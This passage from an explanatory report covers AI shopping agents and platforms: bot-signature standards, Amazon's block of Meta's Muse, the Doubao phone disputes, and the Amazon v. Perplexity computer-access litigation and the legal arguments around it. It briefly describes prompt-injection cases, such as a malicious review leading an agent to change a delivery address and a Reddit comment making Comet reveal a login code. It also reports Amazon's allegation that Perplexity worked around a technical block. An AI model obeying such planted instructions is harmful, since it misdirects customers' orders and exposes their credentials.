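3. The shop fetches the public key from the address and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop applies whatever rule it has for that address. It can allow the request, limit how many more it accepts, or refuse.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol doesn't authenticate the user and can't express that she delegated a task or consented to it. An agent that obeys a malicious kettle review and changes the delivery address would sign that request just as it signs a legitimate order.

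The signature may not cover the order itself. In its simplest form, it covers the name of the shop's site and the agent's own address, so it is valid for any page and any content sent to that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An agent can limit the signature to one page and can include a digest, a short code calculated from the content of the request, but the draft doesn't require either. Even with both, the shop can't tell whether the customer asked for what the agent ordered.

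Most requests on the web are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn against treating a missing signature as a sign that the sender is automated, human or hiding. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a shop that wants to admit certain agents, but the shop can't use it to detect other agents unless signing becomes compulsory.

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the working group adopted its first draft of the standard in September 2026. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI as signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Amazon's AgentCore, a service for developers who build agents, as signing by default. It lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. Akamai confirms that it is working with OpenAI and AgentCore on the protocol. CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify announced in May 2026 that requests it had signed and authenticated would qualify for higher rate limits,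 and that Google began signing some of its bots' requests in June. According to the marketing agency TechWyse, Google still calls this experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and browser names.

Much of this list comes from companies that sell related services, and it doesn't show what share of agents' requests are signed. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues named four agents that didn't sign their requests, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser. All four ran on the user's own computer, where shops have the most trouble recognising agents by other means.

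### Amazon's block of Muse

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it on the evening of 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up stating that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

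Amazon objected that Meta never told it that Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that the agent appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

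In its launch announcement, Meta said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Credentials go into secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them. However, Amazon objected to the capture and storage of credentials, and Meta's statement confirms that it stores them. Like any agent in a logged-in session, Muse can also open the customer's past orders even if it can't see the password.

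Web Bot Auth could settle one of Amazon's objections, since a signature would identify Muse on every visit. It wouldn't settle the others, because Muse would still store credentials and skip the personalised recommendations, which are valuable to both Amazon and its customers. Amazon says it holds its own agent to the standard it asks of Meta. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports its claim that its tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. In September, Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta and wouldn't comment on possible legal action.

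### Chinese apps and the Doubao phone

A similar dispute began in China in December 2025, when the phone maker Nubia, a ZTE brand, released the M153, a prototype with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into its system. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. Users soon reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was closing unexpectedly. Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, from Vietnam, also describes blocked logins at Taobao, Alipay, JD.com and others, and banking apps that refused transactions until the user switched Doubao off. ByteDance responded that the assistant acted only with the user's explicit consent and paused at sensitive steps such as passwords and payments.

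Accounts differ on whether WeChat deliberately blocked the phone's agent. The Hans India's *Fragmented apps, devices hinder agentic AI development in China*, summarising a report from the legal publication Lawfare, lists WeChat among the apps that blocked the agent over fears of fraud and data exposure. A WeChat representative denied any specific action and suggested that the agent might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. The denial is plausible, because a system that detects unusual taps and logins could shut out the agent's users without anyone having decided to ban it.

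ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control still in beta (TechNode, *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*, 2026). Nubia's NaviX Ultra, a phone that includes the assistant, came out two days later. On 24 September, some NaviX owners received warnings about their device when they signed in to Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, and were then logged out. Doubao's team replied that the assistant hadn't performed any operations on Tencent's game systems. Nobody had confirmed the cause by mid-October, but if the team is right, these players lost access because of the phone they owned rather than anything an agent did.

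By then ByteDance had also proposed a set of rules, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers refuse automation for a whole app, a page or an action. Like robots.txt, it relies on the agent's maker to honour the preferences that developers publish, but here the maker wrote the rules and has promised to follow them. If a developer states no preference, the app is treated as open to the assistant, at least in principle.

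When the 30-day consultation ended in October, 151 apps had refused. Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan accounted for 113 of them. Several of these companies compete with ByteDance, and the rival AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused, so security may not be the only motive. Banks and the three largest telecom operators were also on the list, which doesn't include reasons for the refusals.

The number had reached 155 by 21 October, when Doubao itself restricted the assistant's use of banking, payment and lending apps. 최 reports in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동* that financial companies were worried about account security and leaks of personal data. An agent reading the screen might see login codes sent by text message. A mistaken share trade is hard to reverse, and it was unclear whether the bank, the customer, ByteDance or the phone's manufacturer would have to pay for it.

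## What the law lets platforms forbid

A shop that can't reliably block agents by technical means can go to court. Amazon sued Perplexity ten months before it blocked Muse. The case led to the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether an agent's maker breaks a computer-access law when the agent uses a website for a customer. The court ruled against Amazon, but part of the case is still going, and Amazon can also rely on other kinds of law.

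### The federal law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal statute against unauthorised computer access. Congress passed it in 1986, before the web existed. It is a criminal law, but it also allows some victims to sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's guide to the ruling, lists five things that Amazon had to show about Perplexity:

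1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.
5. The result was at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Disputes about websites mostly concern the first two points. If a customer lets a program use her login, a court may have to decide whether she or the program's maker is accessing the shop's computer, and whether her permission is enough.

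California has a similar statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of its Penal Code. Its wording is broader than the federal law's because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. Amazon sued under section 1030(a)(2) of the federal law and section 502(c)(7) of California's, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

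### Power Ventures, Van Buren and hiQ

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant, Power, ran a website that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. Users gave Power access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the users' permission might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook expressly withdrew its own. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out, whatever his friend has agreed to. They also held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA, so Facebook's letter had a legal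 effect that its terms alone didn't.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, and not by looking at permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of it, and compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether a contract can make part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

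In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in. LinkedIn told it to stop, as Facebook had told Power Ventures. But the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting public data probably isn't access "without authorization", because people don't need permission to view a page open to everyone, so the site has no permission to withdraw.

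Under these cases, an agent that reads the public product page for the KT-1702 kettle faces little CFAA risk. The customer's order history is behind a password, so opening it looks more like the conduct in *Power Ventures*. Amazon based its case on those password-protected accounts.

### From a warning letter to an injunction

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a user agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon also alleged that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it.

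On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon sent Perplexity's chief executive a formal demand to stop. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and cited both computer-access statutes. After *Power Ventures*, such a letter can be both a threat to sue and evidence that the platform has withdrawn any permission.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer. In its complaint, Amazon also cited published attacks on Comet and argued that it couldn't manage the security risk when the agent was hidden. Perplexity replied that easier shopping would mean more sales and that Amazon was more interested in showing people adverts, according to Insurance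 Journal (2025).

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, a temporary order that restrains one side while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). This is the reasoning of *Power Ventures*, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes the order as the first to extend that reasoning to AI agents.

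Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to compensate it if the order later proved wrong. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, she refused because she had too little information to estimate what Perplexity would lose from being shut out of password-protected accounts on one site.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold in mid-March while it considered Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). In April, several civil liberties groups filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union joined one (ACLU, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026), and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, joined another (EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended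 consequences" of upholding the order under a law much older than AI agents (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court set the injunction aside on 4 August.

### Why the customer was the one who accessed Amazon

Perplexity had argued that Amazon fell short on all five parts of the CFAA claim. The three judges needed only the first, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. Their reasoning had four steps:

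1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company.
2. Comet's assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be, so it can't be the person who accesses anything.
3. To access a computer is to enter the system itself, and the only computer that contacts Amazon's servers is the user's own. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from it and send back instructions.
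4. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

When a customer uses Comet to buy the kettle, each click happens on her laptop, and her browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. In the court's view, only that request enters Amazon's system.

The second step rules out the software but not Perplexity, because a company can also be a "whoever". Calling the software a tool doesn't settle who is using it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, to which Amazon's side has a reasonable objection. Perplexity's model chooses each click, perhaps while the customer is in another room. If a Perplexity employee had watched the screenshots and moved the pointer remotely, it would seem odd to say that only the customer had accessed the store.

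The court's view is easier to defend if the assistant resembles someone giving directions over the telephone, who may choose every turn but never enters the building. The opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), also notes that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. A test based on which computer contacts the site at least gives judges something they can check. But the result depends on a technical detail that the customer may never notice, and it may change with the next version of the product.

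The court distinguished its own decision in *Power Ventures* on the same detail. Power's systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly, without first passing through a user's computer. The judges in that case had also focused on permission and assumed, with little analysis, that Power was accessing Facebook. Comet was closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case. The extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the district court declined to treat this as access to Facebook's servers. Comet's assistant does much more than collect data, but Perplexity's servers also don't contact the website.

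*Power Ventures* is therefore still good law. In August the court ruled only on access, so it didn't decide whether the customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. If an agent's maker does access a site, a letter like Amazon's may still make that access unauthorised.

The Californian claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers people who cause access. The judges took the user to be the person who accessed the computer or caused the access. This part of the ruling is less convincing, since Perplexity's instructions are at least one cause of every page the browser requests. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that the Californian law is the broader of the two.

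The judges supported their reading of the CFAA with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit like Amazon's, because the same words define the crime. If shopping with Comet were unauthorised access, a customer who used it to buy something might be committing an offence. The court called Amazon's reading novel and far from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court was similarly reluctant to turn commonplace computer use into a crime.

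A company that wants a preliminary injunction also has to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't put right later. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the judges found weak and abstract. Its security concerns didn't persuade them either. Brave had shown that a Reddit comment could make Comet give away a user's login code, but such an attack harms the customer first, and Amazon had to prove harm to itself. Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

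### What the ruling left open

The judges limited their decision to the meaning of access and to how Comet's assistant dealt with Amazon on the evidence they had. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that covers civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

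The judges also ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so they were predicting who would probably win, not deciding the case. Better evidence about how Comet works could still lead to a different result. Cooley says it might matter if the AI company had more control over its agent or if the company's servers contacted the website directly.

Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges, according to FindLaw. The court denied the petition on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, and that it relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could be serious because the August ruling depends on a factual account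 of what those servers do, but it is unproven, and Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about Perplexity's employees "doing the tinkering", might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported that the court had dismissed some of the claims but was allowing those about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

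Amazon didn't have to prove its allegations to get this far, because on a motion to dismiss the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. To win an injunction in March, Amazon needed evidence that it would probably succeed. The December decision therefore doesn't conflict with the August one, and neither establishes what Comet does on a phone.

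### Clouds, passwords and test accounts

Many agents work differently from the version of Comet that the Ninth Circuit considered. The table applies the court's reasoning to some other arrangements. No court has ruled on most of them, so the last column is a prediction.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the shop | Who probably "accesses" it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the customer's own browser | Hers | The customer |
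| Agent in a browser on the provider's servers | The provider's | The provider, though it could argue that the customer does |
| Password on the provider's servers, used only on the customer's device | Hers | The customer |
| Password on the provider's servers, used to log in from there | The provider's | The provider, with facts close to *Power Ventures* |
| Provider's employee testing the agent at work | The company's | The company, through its employee |

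Suppose the customer asks for a kettle and closes her laptop, and the agent shops from a browser in its provider's data centre. The provider's computer requests every page, so the provider can no longer rely on the third step of the court's argument. Cooley warns developers that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't use the customer's computer as a relay.

The provider could still argue that the customer is visiting the shop herself, using a borrowed remote computer. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman mentions a copyright case that raised a similar question. Cablevision offered a video recorder that stored programmes on the company's equipment instead of in the customer's home, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The comparison is weaker for an agent, because Cablevision's customers chose which programme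 to record, while an agent may choose the kettle, the seller and every page it visits along the way.

If courts treat agents that run in the customer's own browser differently from agents that run in the cloud, the law will favour the riskier design in some respects. An agent in the customer's browser can usually reach more of her accounts, and shops find it harder to recognise, but its maker has the stronger defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A developer that moved its agent onto customers' laptops to avoid lawsuits might leave those customers more exposed to attack.

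Perplexity said in 2025 that Comet kept login details on users' devices and never on Perplexity's servers. Storing a password elsewhere wouldn't by itself count as entering a shop's computer, and many people already keep encrypted passwords with an online password manager. Storage matters more when the provider uses the password to log in from its own servers. The provider then holds the customer's password and contacts the shop directly, as Power did with Facebook. The customer's consent may not protect the provider if the shop has already told it to stay away.

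A company's tests of its own agent are harder to defend under the August reasoning. When a Perplexity engineer asks Comet to buy something on Amazon, she is the user, so by the court's logic she accesses the site. If she does this as part of her job, the company probably accesses it too. Perplexity also can't easily claim it didn't know Amazon objected, because Amazon had told it so before Comet's release and again in the October 2025 letter. This may be why the judge thought a claim about employees could survive.

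Perplexity could answer that the engineer has an ordinary customer account and that Amazon never closed it. Amazon would also have to show that the tests, not customers' use of Comet, caused $5,000 of loss. Even if Amazon won, an order against testing wouldn't stop existing customers from using the agent. It could still make the agent worse over time, because a developer can't easily fix the agent's errors at a checkout that its staff are barred from visiting.

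Autonomy is the least predictable factor. The court relied partly on the user's direction, which is clear when a customer types "buy the KT-1702". It is much less clear when she tells a personal agent to keep the kitchen stocked and, three months later, the agent chooses a new seller while she is asleep. Even if her computer sent the request, a court would have to decide how much she must do for the visit to count as hers.

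Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does for its users. The ruling doesn't identify the point at which the provider, instead of the user, becomes the one who legally acts. He thinks this could lead to inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits. A small developer could lose a dispute with a large platform by running out of money before a judge had examined its network traffic.

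### Why iPhones and iPads may be different

The surviving claims about Apple's devices may depend on where the browsing takes place. On a laptop, Perplexity controls the whole browser, which can keep running while the customer does something else. On the iPhone, Apple requires browsers in most countries to use its own engine, WebKit, so Perplexity can't simply copy its desktop version, which uses the same underlying code as Chrome. The iPhone also tends to suspend an app soon after its user switches to another.

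These limits give developers good reason to run mobile agents on their own servers and send only the results to the phone. If Comet's assistant worked this way, Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon directly, and the main fact behind the August ruling would be absent. This design would also fit Amazon's accusation about what Perplexity's servers contradicted.

This is an inference from how phones work. The assistant might instead load Amazon's pages on the phone and use the servers only to interpret screenshots, as it does on a laptop. Records from both companies should be able to settle the point. Amazon's logs would show the network addresses the requests came from, and Perplexity's would show whether its servers fetched the pages.

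If the claims succeed, a company could be liable for offering an agent on an iPhone but not on a Mac, even though a customer would give both agents the same instruction and receive the same product.

### Terms of service and tort claims

A platform that can't use the CFAA can still enforce its contracts. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use, and Amazon relies on those conditions in the pop-up it shows Muse users. If a customer breaks them by sending an agent, Amazon can sue her for breach of contract or, more practically, suspend her account.

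The later history of *hiQ* shows how useful a contract can be to a platform. After hiQ's success in the appeals court, the district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn and a permanent ban. The companies agreed to that judgment, so it isn't a precedent for the amount. hiQ also behaved worse than most shoppers would, since a customer who sends an agent normally uses her own real account.

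Contract claims against individual customers have drawbacks. Damages are meant to cover what the platform lost, and when a customer buys a £36 kettle through an agent, the platform still makes the sale. It may have missed a chance to show her adverts, but that loss is small and hard to prove. Suing thousands of paying customers would also be bad for business. The threat of losing an account, with its order history and saved films, is likely to have more effect.

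Platforms would usually prefer to sue the agent's maker, but the maker may never have accepted their terms. One option is to sue for inducing breach of contract, which applies when an outsider knows of a contract and deliberately gets one side to break it. A warning letter is also useful here as evidence that the maker knew. The maker could reply that the customer decided on her own to use an agent, or that the terms don't clearly forbid it. Ropes & Gray advises platforms to remove the second defence by explicitly mentioning AI-assisted access in their terms.

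Ropes & Gray also lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property. Platforms have used trespass to chattels against programs that burden their servers. In California, the claim requires actual harm. The state's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted emails weren't a trespass if they neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. An agent that opens a dozen pages to buy a kettle puts about as much load on a server as a person doing the same, so the claim looks weak unless a platform can show that agents slow its site down or force it to buy more capacity.

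*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case, suggests that the maker of an automated tool can lose on grounds other than access. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy tickets from Ticketmaster faster than fans could. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the Perplexity ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether the RMG case implies that Amazon should win on a different theory.

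The relay usefully distinguishes the two cases. By Goldman's account, RMG's computers stood between its customers and Ticketmaster, but Perplexity's computers did not stand between its users and Amazon in the version of Comet that the Ninth Circuit considered. RMG also helped brokers take scarce tickets, while an agent that orders a kettle in stock leaves other shoppers no worse off. But Amazon says that Perplexity also worked around a block, and a court might find that more important than the route the requests took.

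If the customer is the one who accesses the site, Goldman suggests that a platform could bring a CFAA claim against her, but such a claim would face several obstacles. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking the terms of use isn't enough by itself. The customer is also entitled to see her own orders, so after *Van Buren* a platform would struggle to argue that they are off limits to her just because she used a tool. The Ninth Circuit relied on lenity partly to avoid making criminals of such users. The risk would be greater for a customer who, after the platform closed her account, opened another under a false name to send the agent back.

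### The position in the EU

The nearest European equivalent of the CFAA is Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems. Article 3 requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access such a system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Under Article 2, access is without right if neither the system's owner nor another right holder has authorised it, or if national law doesn't permit it.

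The EU offence is narrower than Amazon's reading of the CFAA because it requires someone to breach a security measure. An agent that works in a customer's existing session hasn't bypassed a password or any other barrier. The platform would have a better argument if the agent's maker disguised it to defeat a detection system, but a court would first have to decide that the system was a security measure. Recital 17, which guides how courts read the directive, adds that breaking terms of service shouldn't by itself lead to criminal liability. But the directive sets minimum rules, so a member state can define the offence more broadly. The directive also doesn't specify who accesses a shop when an agent acts for a customer.

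Contracts can also restrict automated data collection in Europe. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a flight comparison website had taken data from Ryanair's site, whose terms prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a collection of data, the Database Directive doesn't prevent its owner from restricting its use by contract. National law can still limit such restrictions.

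Consumers have more protection than businesses like PR Aviation. Under Directive 93/13/EEC, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. A European customer who lost her account for using an agent could therefore ask a court to review the ban on agents. The shop might argue that the ban guards against fraud and stolen passwords, and the customer might reply that her agent only bought what she had asked for.

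## Whether platforms should be able to refuse a user's agent

The Ninth Circuit ruled that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, but the ruling concerned only two computer-access laws, one federal and one Californian. It didn't settle whether a shop should be free to refuse an agent that its customer has chosen.

A shop can refuse an agent by blocking it, by closing the account of the customer who uses it, or by suing its maker. Some of Perplexity's supporters objected mainly to lawsuits under hacking statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ACLU told the court that Amazon could disagree with a customer's choice of tool but couldn't use the CFAA to punish it. The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that a company could go beyond banning researchers from its site and make their work a crime by sending them a letter. Someone could agree with both groups and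 still think that a shop may block agents.

### The argument for the customer's agent

The argument for admitting the agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A customer may do the task herself, such as ordering a kettle from her own account.
2. She may choose the tools she does it with.
3. An agent that follows her instructions is such a tool.
4. The shop therefore needs a special reason to refuse the agent, one that wouldn't apply if she placed the order by hand.

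*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues for a strong presumption against blocking a user's agent. It reasons that the agent claims no right of its own and is only the means by which the customer uses a right she already has. A platform could overcome the presumption by pointing to a concrete harm and choosing the least restrictive way to prevent it.

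Perplexity made a similar argument in its appeal, according to PPC Land. It claimed that when a customer visits Amazon with Comet, Perplexity is no more visiting Amazon than Apple is when a customer uses Safari. The ACLU's brief says a service that acts at a user's request stands "in the user's shoes". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined that brief, called the August ruling "a win for user control". Even Judge Chesney, who had ruled for Amazon in March, said at the hearing that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in".

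A shop could object to the first premise on the grounds that the customer's rights come from terms the shop wrote, and those terms may allow only orders placed by hand. A theatre ticket similarly lets its holder watch the play but not film it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, answer by separating what an account holder may do from how she does it. They propose a "delegation right" to have an automated proxy use the account on her behalf. She could revoke the delegation at any time, and the proxy could do nothing that she couldn't do herself. The two sides disagree about whether the shop should control how she uses her account, so a clause in the shop's own terms can't settle the question. But the theatre example shows that some such limits are fair. The theatre bans filming because it harms the production and disturbs the audience, and a shop would need a comparable reason to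 ban agents.

Users' freedom to choose their tools also has limits. A casino may ban a pocket computer that counts cards, although a gambler may try to count them in her head, because the game depends on what players can do unaided. An online game or an auction site would have a better claim to ban agents than most shops, because buying something like a kettle doesn't depend on the buyer's unaided skill.

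### The platform's argument

The platform's side can also be set out in steps:

1. The shop owns the service and pays to run it.
2. It bears much of the cost when an order goes wrong, including fraud, returns and complaints.
3. A business may normally choose which other businesses it deals with.
4. An agent's maker is another business, which offers its own service through the shop.
5. The shop may therefore refuse the agent, even if the customer wants to use it.

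In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon asserts a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group that filed a brief for Amazon, argues that only a site's owner, not its users, can authorise access. In his letter to Perplexity, Kaba said that Amazon had invested billions of dollars in its shopping experience, and he listed the cost of tracing Comet's activity and building defences against it.

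A shopkeeper who owns the building has wide freedom to refuse customers but can't, for example, turn them away because of their race. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post about the ruling, asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly. He accepts that site owners need the power to keep out attackers but expects them to claim more power than they need. He also worries that people could face legal risk for visiting a site without first checking its rules, and he doesn't expect an easy answer.

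The evidence that agents impose costs on Amazon is mixed. Kaba's letter describes an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", which in 2024 ordered goods for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers could have had trouble returning those goods. Comet avoids that problem by using the customer's own account. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon had produced no evidence of customer complaints about the assistant. That is only weak evidence that the assistant works well, since customers who paid too much may never find out. Amazon presumably did incur costs in tracing Comet, but part of them arose because it had decided to block the agent.

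A platform's freedom to choose its business partners matters less when customers have few alternatives. If a small kettle shop refuses agents, its customers can buy the same kettle elsewhere. Amazon is the world's largest company by sales, according to the EFF, and an agent that can't search its store is much less useful for comparing prices.

The two arguments conflict most directly over whether an agent's maker supplies a tool or sells a service. Amazon has a stronger claim to decide whether to take part if Perplexity sells a shopping service than if it supplies a tool, because with a tool Amazon is dealing only with its own customer. The same product can be both, so the answer may depend on how the agent works and how its maker earns money.

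### Scale and injection

Unlike an ordinary browser, which requests the pages its user chooses, an agent chooses many pages itself and can work while the user sleeps. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that agents can do things no person could do alone, but point out that developers can restrict them to tasks their users could perform. The restriction also has to limit the number of requests. If a million customers each told an agent to check the price of a kettle every hour, the shop would receive 24 million requests a day.

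Courts have sometimes treated such traffic as a legal harm. Pattison and colleagues cite *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which a court restrained a company whose program collected auction listings and accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But a shop can control excess traffic by limiting how often each account requests a page. The customer's agent could still buy her kettle, so the volume of traffic alone doesn't justify a complete ban.

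Prompt injection is a better reason to treat agents differently. A browser only displays a malicious review, but an agent may follow the instructions in it. If one review misled thousands of agents, the shop would have to handle the refunds. Customers who read the review themselves pose no comparable risk.

The shop controls some of that risk because it publishes the reviews. It could scan them for planted instructions or give agents a version of the page without reviews. It could also let the agent place ordinary orders but require the customer to confirm a new delivery address herself. Blocking agents from the shop doesn't protect them from malicious instructions on other sites, such as the Reddit comment in Brave's attack. If the shop's own assistant reads the same reviews, the shop would have to explain why that assistant is safe enough but an outside one isn't.

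### Whether refusal protects customers or advertising

Amazon argues that customers need protection because agents shop badly. Customer Experience Dive quotes its complaint that they offer no personalisation and often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. Kaba's letter adds that Comet doesn't let customers add products to a delivery already on its way, an option that can save time and packaging. These are ordinary defects that a better agent could avoid.

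Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is advertising. Amazon has a $68.6 billion advertising business, according to PPC Land, and an agent can skip the adverts. Perplexity's appeal brief cites Amazon's complaint that advertisers don't pay to show adverts to automated agents. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which more than 300 million people used in 2025 and which generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. According to the EFF's brief, Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon and can't compare them with other shops' products.

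If Amazon refuses agents only to protect customers, it should admit one that identifies itself, keeps passwords safe and gets prices right. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) points out that Amazon reserves "sole discretion" to refuse even agents that identify themselves. The newsletter also notes that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and signed a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI, so it may have reason to favour some agents over others. But Amazon says it welcomes discussions with agent makers and expects to find ways to work with them. Its motives are probably mixed, and a security concern can be genuine even if acting on it is also profitable.

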